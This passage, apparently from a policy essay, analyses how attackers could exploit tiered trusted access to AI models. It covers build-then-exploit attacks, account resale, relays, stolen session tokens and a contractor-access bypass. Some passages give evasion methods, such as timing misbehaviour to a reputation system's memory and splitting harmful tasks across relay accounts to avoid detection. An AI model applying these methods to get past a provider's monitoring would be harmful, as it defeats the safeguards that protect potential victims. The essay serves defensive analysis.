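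Employee seats are the most vulnerable way of passing on trust. In EigenTrust, a member who vouches for more people gives each of them less trust, but an organisation's hundredth employee gets the same access as its first. The total trust passed on is therefore limited only by the cap on seats, not by the size of the attack edge. Some organisations don't have to choose who gets access. Team plans include every user, and on several cloud services approved access applies to every workspace, so anyone the organisation lets into a workspace may be able to use it.

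Suppose, purely for illustration, that one employee in a thousand would misuse the access, and that organisations can't tell which.

| Who holds access | Chance that at least one would misuse it |
|---|---|
| A full Specialized Access team (25) | 2.5% |
| A full Red Team Access team (75) | 7% |
| Fifty full Red Team Access teams (3,750) | 98% |
| One Defense Access organisation with 1,000 users | 63% |

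The caps keep the risk from any one organisation fairly low, but the total risk grows with every organisation that Anthropic approves. It is sensible that Defense Access has the weakest limit on numbers, because it unlocks the least dangerous work and a cap would mostly hurt large, honest employers. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about peer-to-peer networks, where counting the people a member has introduced doesn't separate attackers from honest members who know many others.

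These figures assume that bad employees are scattered at random. An organisation that hires carelessly is more likely to have one, and if criminals run the organisation, they can fill all 75 seats with their own people. In the upper two tiers, only members of the named team are eligible, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice something odd about them beforehand. This doesn't help if the people on the list are real professionals who intend to pass the results to somebody else.

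Anthropic can withdraw an organisation's access, so one bad employee could make the whole team lose access. This gives an administrator a stronger reason to be careful than the average in Trust by Association does. The threat is less credible to a large hospital or bank, because carrying it out would leave an important defender without help. It also does little to deter a front company that needs access for only a few weeks.

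Such a company would resemble the spies in Kamvar's simulation. Its own staff could do honest security work for as long as necessary and make no suspicious requests, while the company assigned a few seats to people who misused them. Anthropic would have to trace the misuse to the employer that assigned the seat, then decide whether the employer had been deceived or had known.

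## Building a good record in order to abuse it

In a build-then-exploit attack, a front company might do honest security work until it wants its access for something else. One person with a single account can do the same. Identity checks and careful sponsors offer little protection, because the applicant's name, job and past work may all be genuine. The remaining defense is the user's record, and how much it helps depends on how the AI provider uses past conduct to decide future access.

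### From a record to a score

One standard formula gives a user with *s* good acts and *f* bad ones this score:

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The score is the expected chance that the next act will be good. It comes from the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. The calculation starts by treating every rate of good behaviour, from never to always, as equally likely, then updates on each act. A newcomer gets 0.5, and eight good acts raise that to 0.9. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe a spam-detection scheme that rates groups of internet addresses this way.

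After 98 good acts, a user's score is 99/100, or 0.99. One grave abuse lowers it only to 99/101, or 0.98. If access required a score of at least 0.9, the user would lose access only after the eleventh abuse.

The formula counts acts without weighing how much harm each one does. It also assumes that a user's chance of behaving well stays the same over time, but an attacker can choose when to start misbehaving. The longer the good record, the less a single abuse moves the score. Some systems strengthen this effect on purpose. Prost mentions Sporas, which reduces the size of changes to the scores of highly reputed users. That keeps the scores of honest long-time users steady, but it would also slow the drop in score for a long-time user who began abusing the system.

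### Many cheap good acts before a costly bad one

In a controlled experiment on eBay, buyers of vintage postcards paid 7.6% more to a seller with a solidly positive record, according to the University of Michigan's *Reputation valuable for eBay sellers*. Buyers and sellers on eBay rate each other after each sale, and a one-cent sale could raise a score just as a large one could.

Jennifer Brown and John Morgan of the University of California, Berkeley, searched eBay for listings that made sense only as a way of collecting ratings. Between June and December 2005 they found 6,526 of them, posted by 526 sellers, and 5,127 of the items sold. More than 80% of the listings had a fixed price of one cent, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale after fees. The researchers bought copies of a "Positive Feedback Ebook" for a cent each. The advice in it was to buy 100 nearly free items to reach a score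 of 100 within days.

One seller posted 304 such offers, lost $87.64 overall and reached a score of 598. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007) reports that the same seller then listed plots of undeveloped land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000, and received no positive feedback on any of those sales. This doesn't prove fraud, but it shows how cheap the preparation could be, since the seller had spent only about 4% of the lowest opening bid.

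The obvious remedy is to give more weight to acts with higher stakes. *Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* describes a scheme called PeerTrust, which includes a factor that separates critical transactions from minor ones. Suppose that all 304 of the land seller's offers sold for a cent each. Under the beta formula, the seller would score 0.997, and one fraudulent land sale would reduce the score only to 0.993. If *s* and *f* counted dollars instead of sales, the seller would score 0.80 from the penny sales, and a $2,200 fraud would reduce the score to 0.002.

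Weighting by price works only if prices are hard to fake, which they weren't on Taobao, China's largest marketplace for small sellers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, monitored five services that arranged fake purchases for Taobao sellers. Over two months in 2014 they recorded 219,165 tasks from more than 11,000 sellers. The goods averaged about $16 per task, but the seller either supplied that money or paid the buyer back. Each fake purchase therefore cost the seller only a commission of roughly 30 cents, plus about 40 cents for a parcel-tracking number if the goods were supposed to be physical.

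The services also had workers imitate real customers. A typical task required the worker to look at three other shops first, spend five minutes on the product page and pretend to chat with the seller. Sellers could insist on workers with old Taobao accounts that had not made too many fake purchases.

Xu and colleagues identified 4,109 shops using the services by carrying out tasks themselves, and compared them with 4,000 randomly chosen shops of similar age and type. Among clothing shops, the largest category, those using the services gained a median of 22 to 30 reputation points in four weeks, while the median for the others was zero. Taobao had penalised only 89 of the 4,109 shops (2.2%), by closing them or resetting their scores to zero.

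One of the services also sold points in bulk, at $96 for 251 points and $2,080 for 10,001. The researchers could follow the shops of 12 buyers, two of whom lost their entire score within ten days. That share is much higher than 2.2%, perhaps because a sudden jump in score is easier to notice, but 12 shops are too few to be sure.

Most of these sellers probably wanted customers and didn't plan to disappear with their money, so the study measures how cheaply someone can fake a record, not how often people then abuse it. Building a record honestly cost newcomers more. *Reputation premium and reputation management*, which followed a random quarter of all Taobao sellers, found that new sellers cut their prices to attract sales and ratings, which reduced their revenue and made them less likely to survive.

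### Alternating between good and bad behaviour

An attacker doesn't have to use up a reputation all at once. They can misbehave until their score drops, rebuild it with good behaviour and start again. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score to make this expensive:

*TV* = *αR* + *βH* + *γ*(*R* − *H*)

*R* is the user's average rating in the latest period, and *H* is the average over the earlier periods that the system stores. The last term accounts for changes in behaviour, and its weight *γ* is small when behaviour improves and larger when it gets worse, so users lose trust faster than they gain it.

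One of their tests used *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.8, and *γ* = 0.05 for improvement and 0.2 for decline. With a memory of five equally weighted periods, these values give the following scores.

| Periods since the change | Perfect user turns entirely bad | Entirely bad user turns perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

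If access required a score of 0.8, a user with a perfect score would lose access after one bad period and regain it after one good one. After two or more bad periods in a row, the user would need five good ones to regain access. By the sixth good period, the bad ones would no longer affect the score, and the attacker would have a perfect score again.

Srivatsa and colleagues also tried a harsher version of *H*, which weights each past period by the inverse of its rating. Four perfect periods and one rated 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.82, but the harsher version gives 0.36. An honest user with one equally bad period would lose as much of their score as an attacker.

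The effort this attack takes depends heavily on the length of the reputation system's memory. In a simulated network of 1,024 participants, some attackers switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods. Lengthening the memory from five periods to fifteen made the attack take almost five times as much effort, measured as the good behaviour not yet reflected in an attacker's score minus the bad behaviour not yet reflected in it. Attackers who know the memory's length can minimise their effort by matching their cycles to it.

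A longer history takes more storage, so TrustGuard uses "fading memories", which store recent periods in detail and older ones as averages over increasingly long stretches. Eight stored numbers can cover about 256 periods. In the simulation, a participant that had behaved badly for 100 periods recovered its reputation in ten when the system kept only the last ten periods, but fading memories prevented this. An attacker could still wait for all 256 periods to pass.

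ARRep, a scheme that Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe, uses a simpler kind of fading that gives each experience slightly less weight than the one after it. If the discount is 10% per act, one abuse lowers a long perfect record from 1 to 0.9, a much bigger drop than under the beta formula. But the same discount also makes the abuse fade sooner, so 22 further good acts bring the score back to 0.99.

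An AI company can close an account after one serious abuse, which is a much harsher penalty than any of these formulas produces. Gradual scores are useful mainly for ambiguous conduct, where a single refused request might mean nothing. When the harm is serious, the main difficulty is detecting it in time.

### Harm done before the reports arrive

TrustGuard finds that a good formula for scoring trust loses much of its benefit when disputes are settled slowly. In one version of the system, a trusted third party settles disputes between participants but is online only some of the time. An attacker with a high score can cheat everyone while the third party is offline, and the score stays high until the third party returns and settles all the disputes at once.

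Something similar happened on Amazon. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. A reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged about $6. The team tracked roughly 1,500 such products between October 2019 and June 2020, along with competing products for comparison.

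When recruiting began, the products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, compared with 23% for competitors, so it could often tell which products had a problem. But half the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the average delay was over 100 days. Half the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so sellers had usually finished before Amazon reacted. The researchers saw no sign that Amazon banned the sellers afterwards.

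Customers were slow to correct the ratings. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, most sharply for new products. He et al. conclude that sellers mostly used fake reviews to hide poor quality rather than to help good new products get started. A high rating hadn't helped anyone distinguish poor products from good ones, since these products already averaged 4.4 stars before the recruiting that the team observed.

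A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* explains that such sellers have to draw on a fairly small pool of people, so their products share an unusual number of reviewers. Looking for this overlap can expose anyone who buys a reputation from a common supplier, but not an attacker who built up a record alone.

### Exit scams

Darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell drugs, test reputation severely because a cheated buyer can't go to the police. Reputation seems to work there for everyday trade. For three types of drug, Espinosa's *Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets* estimated that a randomly chosen seller on the Hansa market had a better than 83% chance of sending the goods. But reviews are so favourable that they don't distinguish sellers well. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* reports that 97.8% of 184,804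 ratings on the Silk Road market were positive. Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* had found the same pattern in eBay data from 1999. A seller's eBay profile did predict later performance, but eBay's net score was far from the best predictor available.

*Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) is the most thorough study of darknet sellers and covers eight markets between 2011 and 2023. In seven of them, sellers disappeared at a 33% to 64% lower rate for each extra point of average feedback on a five-point scale. Feedback was much less useful over the short term. The lowest-scoring fifth of sellers generally lasted only slightly less time than a random fifth. Sellers leave for many innocent reasons, so this isn't a direct test of fraud, but it suggests that a score gives little warning of who is about to leave.

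The people who run these markets carry out the largest build-then-exploit attacks. A market usually holds a buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive, so a trusted market holds a lot of its buyers' money. In an exit scam, the operators shut the site and keep the money. *Dark Ending* (Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, 2023) classifies the closures of 21 major markets since 2019 as ten exit scams, six voluntary closures and five police operations. Empire Market, the largest of its time, disappeared in 2020 with around $30 million. The administrators of Aurora Market told an interviewer that greedy operators would run off with three to five million after about five months, and they carried out an exit scam themselves roughly three months later.

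A more recent case is Abacus Market, which had been running for almost four years when it went offline in July 2025. According to TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, June had been its best month ever, with $6.3 million in sales. In late June, users began reporting that they couldn't withdraw their money. Average daily deposits then fell from $230,000 to $13,000. Customers had reacted quickly, but they couldn't recover what they had already paid in. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, considers an exit scam likely without ruling out a secret police seizure. Police have hidden such seizures before, so some of the closures that researchers count as exit scams may have been seizures.

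Some operators keep exploiting their users after the exit. *Incognito Darknet Market Mass-Extorts Buyers* (Krebs on Security, 2024) reports that during its exit scam in 2024, Incognito Market threatened to publish users' details unless they paid. The market asked $100 of its lowest-level sellers and $20,000 of its highest. Brett Johnson, a reformed cybercriminal quoted in the article, believes that every darknet market ends in an exit scam unless the police shut it down first. The six voluntary closures suggest he is exaggerating.

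Operators behave well as long as staying in business is worth more than leaving with the money in escrow. If the market earns *h* a week and has a weekly chance *x* of closing for other reasons, staying is worth about *h*/*x*. At $50,000 a week and a 2% chance of closure, that is $2.5 million. If police pressure raises the chance to 5%, the value of staying falls to $1 million, and a smaller sum in escrow is enough to tempt the operators to leave. TRM Labs offers a similar explanation for Abacus. Police had seized Abacus's main competitor in June.

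The same reasoning applies to an approved user of an AI model. Greater access makes eventual abuse more rewarding, and a user who expects to lose access soon has little reason to protect it. A company that announces the end of a programme months ahead, or tells a partner that it won't renew their access, weakens the user's incentive to behave well.

### The attacker's sum

Preparing an account costs *c* + *mT*, where *c* is the price of the identity, *m* is the weekly upkeep and *T* is the number of weeks before the company grants trust. The abuse then brings in *v* a week, and each week the company has a chance *d* of banning the account. The abuse lasts 1/*d* weeks on average, so the expected revenue is *v*/*d*.

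Suppose an identity costs $30, plus $20 a week to maintain, and the attacker must wait 12 weeks before abusing it. The attacker spends $270 by the end of the wait. If the abuse is then worth $500 a week and the chance of a ban is 25% each week, the attacker gains $2,000 on average. The company could change these numbers in several ways.

| Change | Expected take | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
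| None | $2,000 | $270 | $1,730 |
| Weekly chance of a ban rises to 90% | $556 | $270 | $286 |
| Company bans every abuser after one week | $500 | $270 | $230 |
| Wait rises to 52 weeks | $2,000 | $1,070 | $930 |
| User forfeits a $2,000 deposit when banned | $2,000 | $2,270 | −$270 |

An attacker who is sure to be banned still profits if the ban takes a week to arrive. If the chance of a ban is 25%, the probation period would have to last almost two years to make the attack unprofitable. Honest users would have to wait just as long, and in computer security that delay would use up much of the time defenders are supposed to have before attackers catch up.

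The deposit works because honest users get it back. It also deters an attacker who plans to stop early and reclaim it. Each further week of abuse earns $500 but carries a 25% chance of losing $2,000, so on average the attacker gains nothing by continuing and never recovers the $270. The deposit has to be at least *v*/*d*, so better monitoring allows a smaller one.

Deposits have the same drawback as the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick considered, since $2,000 is trivial for a bank but too much for many students. Honest users also lose money when the company bans them by mistake. If that happens to one in a thousand of them each week, a $2,000 deposit costs the average honest user $2 a week, or about $100 a year. The company also has to prove misuse convincingly enough to justify keeping the money.

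### When one success is enough

This calculation assumes that the attacker earns a steady income from abuse and loses it when banned. An attacker who needs only one success has no such income to lose. Suppose an attacker needs one week of trusted access to prepare an extortion worth $1 million, and the company bans 90% of abusers within that week. The attacker has a 10% chance of success, worth $100,000 on average. After subtracting $270 for preparation and $1,800 for the 90% chance of losing the $2,000 deposit, the attacker still expects to gain about $98,000.

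The deposit would have to be about $111,000 to remove the profit, and few honest applicants could afford that. If the attacker wants to cause harm rather than make money, a deposit works only if it exceeds what they can pay. Taking months to build a good record hardly matters to this attacker either, since it adds a few hundred dollars to a plan that may already cost far more.

Forfeiting a deposit wouldn't undo the damage. On eBay, a defrauded buyer loses roughly the price of the item, so a deposit could in principle cover the loss. Abuse of a trusted AI account may harm a hospital with no connection to the user or the company, and the damage may cost much more than the user could pay.

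### What a clean history of AI use is worth

Sellers on a marketplace have to give up goods that somebody wants in order to build a good record, whereas using an AI model well benefits the user. An attacker who also works as a programmer can spend the probation period getting help with ordinary code, and that help may be worth more than the subscription. If so, *m* falls to zero or below for the attacker, and a long probation period only delays the attack.

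A clean history is therefore weak evidence that a user is honest. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is an attacker, and that 98% of honest users and 90% of attackers complete a 12-week probation without a violation. About one in 1,090 of those with clean records is then an attacker, so the probation has barely improved the odds. A credential that half of honest applicants hold and only 1% of attackers can obtain would reduce the share to about one in 50,000, but it would also exclude half of the honest applicants.

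Bad acts are also less likely to reach the record. A buyer who receives an empty box knows which seller to blame, but the victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which account. Suppose a user with 98 harmless requests makes ten harmful ones, and the company has a 5% chance of learning about each. There is a 60% chance that it learns of none. It would then count all ten as good behaviour, and the user's score would rise from 0.990 to 0.991.

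Prost found a related problem in his simulated network, where members risk their own reputation when they criticise others' work. The network could seldom settle a criticism because the necessary evidence was rarely available, and stricter penalties don't help when nobody can prove an accusation.

AI companies have one advantage over marketplaces because they can log every request themselves and don't rely on ratings from users, so accomplices can't add false praise to the record. Srivatsa and colleagues similarly noted that a central authority such as eBay could eliminate ratings for transactions that never took place. But the penny sales on eBay were real transactions, and an attacker's harmless requests would be real too. The company would also have to judge the stakes of each request without a price to go by, and the text of a dual-use request may not make them clear.

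A history of use can still be informative if the company examines its contents. Months of work on one firm's systems, in the pattern a defender's job would produce, support an applicant's story better than an absence of violations does. Imitating that work also takes more effort than waiting. The Taobao services show that people will sell convincing imitations of normal behaviour for less than a dollar, but those imitations covered only a few minutes of shopping.

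### Records that are harder to fake

The case for using records is much stronger when they come from outside the AI service. A good record separates honest applicants from attackers if honest people acquire it through their normal work but an attacker would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. Years of employment at a security firm and a history of finding and reporting vulnerabilities both fit this description. A criminal who reported flaws to build such a record would give up the chance to sell or exploit each one.

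Cuevas and Christin's results give this argument some support. When they predicted which darknet sellers would earn the most, leaving out feedback scores reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, while leaving out revenue reduced it by an average of 16 points. They suggest that one reason is that a long sales history is hard to fake, whereas signals that anyone can buy cheaply predict little. But on Taobao, fake purchases inflated sales and ratings together, so how far a record can be trusted depends on how much it costs to fake that kind of record on that platform.

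Anthropic applies the same principle to Red Team Access. It asks applicants for credentials from outside its own service, and their conduct on the service matters after they are admitted. This division is sensible because one can learn much more about a user from a violation than from a month without one.

Even hard-to-fake records have weaknesses. A credited vulnerability proves skill, which a dangerous attacker also needs, and someone with a genuine career can still change sides or take a bribe. Such records can also become easier to earn. Researchers can now use AI models to find unknown vulnerabilities by the hundred, so one credited discovery is weaker evidence of years of expertise than it used to be. A company that accepts such credits would need to check how old they are and whether they fit the rest of the applicant's career. An attacker could buy one recent discovery, but would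 find it much harder, after deciding to attack, to assemble a series of reports over several years, each confirmed at the time by a different software maintainer.

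## Bought, stolen and shared accounts

A record confirmed over several years is difficult to fake, but it belongs to an account or a firm, and the person behind it can change. The holder may sell the account, lend it, rent out part of it or have it stolen. An AI company that keeps trusting the account is then relying on evidence about someone other than the current user.

### Who buys a good name

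Economists have studied the same problem in firms, whose reputation belongs to a name that the owner can sell. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, in a market where clients can't see when a name is sold. Owners in this model always trade names, whether the market lasts for a limited time or forever. The model has no equilibrium, or stable outcome, in which only good firms buy good names.

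A simplified example shows why. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a client if it succeeds, and clients pay in advance what they expect it to be worth. Good firms succeed 90% of the time and bad firms 30%. Half of all newcomers are good, so a firm with a new name earns $60 for its first job. Its second job pays $75 if the first succeeded and $37.50 if it failed.

Now suppose clients believe that only good firms own old, respected names. Such a name earns $90 a job whoever owns it, even after a failure, because clients blame the failure on bad luck.

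| | Good firm | Bad firm |
|---|---|---|
| Two jobs under a respected name | $180.00 | $180.00 |
| Two jobs under a new name, on average | $131.25 | $108.75 |
| Most the firm would pay for the respected name | $48.75 | $71.25 |

The bad firm can outbid the good one for a respected name because the good firm could earn a decent record by itself. Bad firms therefore buy the respected names, so the clients' belief is false.

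A later paper, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), again finds in its model that better firms can't set themselves apart by buying better names. The price of a name still rises after a success and falls after a failure. So a record can remain informative on average even when the market for names doesn't keep bad buyers out.

Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, asked which reputations competent and inept firms prefer to buy. In their model, competent firms choose between high and low effort, while inept firms can manage only low effort. Clients see imperfect signs of how hard a firm has tried. Firms occasionally leave, and competent and inept newcomers compete to buy the reputations they leave behind. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they hope to improve. Inept ones do better buying either a low reputation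 or a very high one that they can run down.

The success rates from the first example give the following beliefs that a firm is good, before and after one job, which show where the difference comes from.

| Before the job | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 93.4% |

A good firm gains most from proving itself when clients are undecided. Once clients are 99% sure that a firm is good, a good firm has almost nothing left to prove, but a bad one can fail twice in a row and clients will still think it is probably good. Someone who plans to misuse a trusted account is in the bad firm's position, so the best account for them to buy is the one with the most trust to use up.

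Filipovich (2000) tested whether a market for names keeps sellers honest, using several model economies with poorly informed buyers, and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. Such a market might have reduced exit scams, because an owner about to retire has a reason to behave well to the end if a clean name sells for more.

### Why buyers of trusted accounts are likely to be worse

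In these models, good firms have some reason to buy a name. But an honest security researcher who qualifies for a trusted tier can apply for it, and so has little reason to buy an account. The buyers will mostly be people who would fail the check, both attackers and honest people whom the rules exclude, such as programmers in countries the company does not serve.

Even a small trade in accounts could therefore put many more trusted accounts in attackers' hands. Suppose one original holder in 1,000 is an attacker, 2% of accounts are sold without the company noticing, and half the buyers are attackers. The share of attackers rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 90. Stricter admission checks would hardly affect that figure, because nearly all of the attackers bought accounts that had already passed the checks.

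A buyer can also acquire an approved firm. A small penetration testing company might have the accreditation, certified staff and client references that Anthropic asks for, and its new owner would inherit all three. This costs far more than a stolen password and leaves a legal record, but everything in the firm's application would have been true.

Reputation can pass to a new owner even when the sale is visible. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) modelled a market in which customers notice a change of owner, and found that they still expect the new owner to be good and that firms with good owners sell at a premium. An AI company can be less trusting than these customers by suspending access and asking the new owner to apply, but only if it learns of the sale.

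### The relay market

Most of the known trade is in temporary shares of accounts, which relays sell without handing over the accounts themselves. Chinese developers use relays, which they call transfer stations, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve mainland China.

Qian describes a supply chain in which most participants handle only one or two steps. Account merchants obtain accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide phone numbers and foreign payment cards. The relay operator forwards the traffic and replaces accounts as the provider closes them. The operator's customers are individual developers, businesses, app makers and secondary resellers. If the provider shuts down one operator, the merchants and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

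Resellers operate fairly openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that they advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment through ordinary Chinese payment apps. It also describes about six tenants of one Beijing office building who sell such access. That detail comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which attributes it to one occupant of the building, who counted six such sellers among roughly 30 tenants.

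Nobody has published a reliable total for the market. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models. The timing suggests customers want the latest capabilities, but Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools, says its data cannot confirm the cause.

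The White House and Anthropic have described relays mainly as tools Chinese laboratories use to copy American models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Qian thinks the focus on laboratories misreads the market, whose customers include professors, students and hobbyists. The two accounts are compatible, because a relay can serve both groups, and a laboratory's requests are easier to hide among those of thousands of students.

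### How relays undercut the official price

Qian writes that relays usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, which is 70–90% below the official price. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8% at the ten cheapest relays he tracked. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $63.

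Part of the discount comes from differences in the provider's own prices. Relays collect the free credit on new accounts ($5 at Anthropic, according to Qian), resell other people's unused allowances, and use educational or corporate discounts. They also divide flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. If a $200 monthly plan allowed $2,000 worth of use at pay-as-you-go rates, a relay selling all of it at 15% of the official price would collect $300 and make a $100 profit without using stolen cards or fake documents.

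Accounts opened with stolen payment cards cost relays almost nothing. Qian could not establish how large a share of the supply they make up.

Some relays save money by giving customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 relays and found widespread substitution. On a medical benchmark, the model relays sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00%, while Gemini 2.5 scored 83.82% through Google's official service. A customer who asks for help with an email may never notice the difference.

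Relays that substitute a different model for the one they advertise are less useful to an attacker, but substitution isn't a dependable safeguard. Someone who wants a working exploit can test it by running it, and can switch relays if it fails. Customers are most likely to keep paying for the wrong model if their requests are easy or the answers are hard to check.

The third source of income, selling customers' records, is less certain. A relay's server handles every question and answer in full, and records of programmers working with a strong model could help train another one. According to Qian, several Chinese developers have said that relays use cheap access to attract customers and make their profit from the records. Datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate online, but Qian says it is unverified whether relays systematically sell these records, and to whom.

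### What the provider sees

A relay doesn't hide the request, because the model has to read it. It hides where the request came from.

| | Customer connects directly | Customer uses a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | The provider sees it | The provider sees it |
| Internet address | The customer's | The relay's |
| Name and payment details | The customer's | Those on the relay's account |
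| The customer's earlier requests | Together in one account | Spread over several accounts and mixed with other people's |
| Result of a ban | The customer loses access | The relay switches to another account |

A relay built on ordinary accounts gives its customers anonymity and a low price, but they remain under the default safeguards. The provider's classifiers still examine each request, and the default model will usually refuse the same requests through the relay that it refuses directly.

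The provider loses the connection between one request and the next. Suppose an attacker splits a harmful task into ten innocent-looking requests and the relay assigns each to one of 200 accounts at random. The chance that all ten arrive on different accounts is 80%. With 20,000 accounts, roughly the size of the network Anthropic described in February, it is 99.8%. A reviewer who looks at any one of those accounts would then see only one of the ten requests, mixed in with many strangers' requests.

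Anthropic's Clio system, which searches for patterns across accounts, has exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Qian argues that a staged attack through relays would be much harder to find this way, because spam is repetitive and the parts of a staged attack need not look alike. That seems right, though she cites no such attack, and her comparison between a blocked programmer and a terrorist is about what the same route would make possible.

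Relays also weaken deterrence, because the trail from an attack leads to whoever opened the account. The relay may have its own customer records, but it has little reason to share them, and customers can pay in cryptocurrency.

A relay that got hold of a trusted account would probably waste it by adding it to a general pool, because hundreds of customers asking about homework, marketing and web design would look nothing like a security team. Selling the account privately to one buyer who wanted looser safeguards would attract less attention and bring in more money. A survey of public relay prices is therefore a poor way to find out whether such sales happen.

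### Stolen accounts

A thief can use an account without paying its holder or persuading them to take part. A browser keeps someone signed in to an online service by storing a session token, a piece of data that the service accepts in place of a new login. Software uses an API key for the same purpose. Anyone who copies either one can use the account without its password, and the service may have no sign that the user has changed.

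Kirk analysed a file of stolen data posted on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of session tokens that were still valid and dozens of working API keys. The tokens were for accounts with large technology companies as well as AI services. Those for Google, Microsoft and Amazon were general sign-in tokens, so the number of stolen AI accounts is smaller than the number of tokens. Kirk doesn't estimate how many AI accounts were stolen, and one file can't show how common such infections are among AI users.

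Even a low infection rate can put a group of trusted users at high risk. If each person had a 1% chance of losing a credential this way in a year, a full Red Team Access team of 75 would have a 53% chance of losing at least one. Security professionals may protect their machines better than most people, but they are also attractive targets, and some handle malware at work.

Thieves have mostly used stolen access in bulk. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google's threat analysts and its incident response firm Mandiant, uses the term LLMjacking for running AI models at somebody else's expense. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes the report as finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totalled $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. The victims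 were financial, retail, technology and transport businesses in the Americas and Asia Pacific.

In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Several of the victims had never switched on the AI services. The thieves entered their cloud accounts and activated the services themselves, so a company can have its AI access stolen without knowing it had any.

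Kirk separately mentions a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill in April and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. The larger loss may be one of the incidents that Google later described, so adding the two reports together could count it twice.

Victims usually notice this kind of theft because the bill is enormous. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, has warned that even a large jump in the bill may look normal at a company that has just begun using AI. A thief who wanted answers to only six questions would add perhaps a few dollars, too little for the customer to notice. The provider might still see an unusual location or topic.

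### Cheap access with a guarantee

Thieves use some of this access themselves and sell the rest. Sugue describes gateways that pool many stolen keys and sell access to them. One offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while the victim's account ran up almost $1 million in charges. Sellers can charge so little because they don't pay for the computing.

Hultquist described similar findings in a Financial Times interview published on 26 September 2026. Google's researchers had found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on dark web markets at discounts of up to 97%, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). The most expensive personal plans for ChatGPT and Claude cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would cut to $6.

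Some of these sellers also promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the first account, so a ban no longer ends the abuse. The buyer loses only the time it takes to receive a new login, and the seller bears the cost of the ban.

Suppose the company bans a quarter of such accounts each week and a replacement costs the seller $5. The guarantee would cost the seller an average of $1.25 a week, or a little over $5 a month, which a seller charging $6 could barely afford. The offer makes commercial sense only if bans are rarer or replacements cost much less than $5, as logins copied in bulk from infected machines would. In both cases, the guarantee suggests that sellers expect bans and can afford to replace the banned accounts.

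A seller would find it much harder to guarantee a trusted account, because seats in the upper tiers are few and each ban might lead investigators to the rest of the team. The seller would need a stock of spare accounts from unrelated organisations. A buyer who needed only one successful attack might not care about a guarantee.

In *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, 龙 describes Hultquist's concern that defenders pay full price for models while attackers use the same ones for almost nothing. The difference is trivial for a small attack, but AI agents that search thousands of systems for weaknesses can use a lot of computing power. Theft therefore lets attackers operate at a larger scale, even when the stolen access has no looser safeguards.

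### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a private group used a contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview, bypassing the selection process that had limited the model to about 40 organisations.

This case is more relevant to tiered access than the resale of ordinary subscriptions is, because the model itself was restricted. A short list of approved organisations can make access look narrower than it is. If each of 40 organisations gave access to 25 employees and ten contractors, 1,400 people could use the model. At the illustrative rate of one untrustworthy person in 1,000, there would be a 75% chance that the group included at least one.

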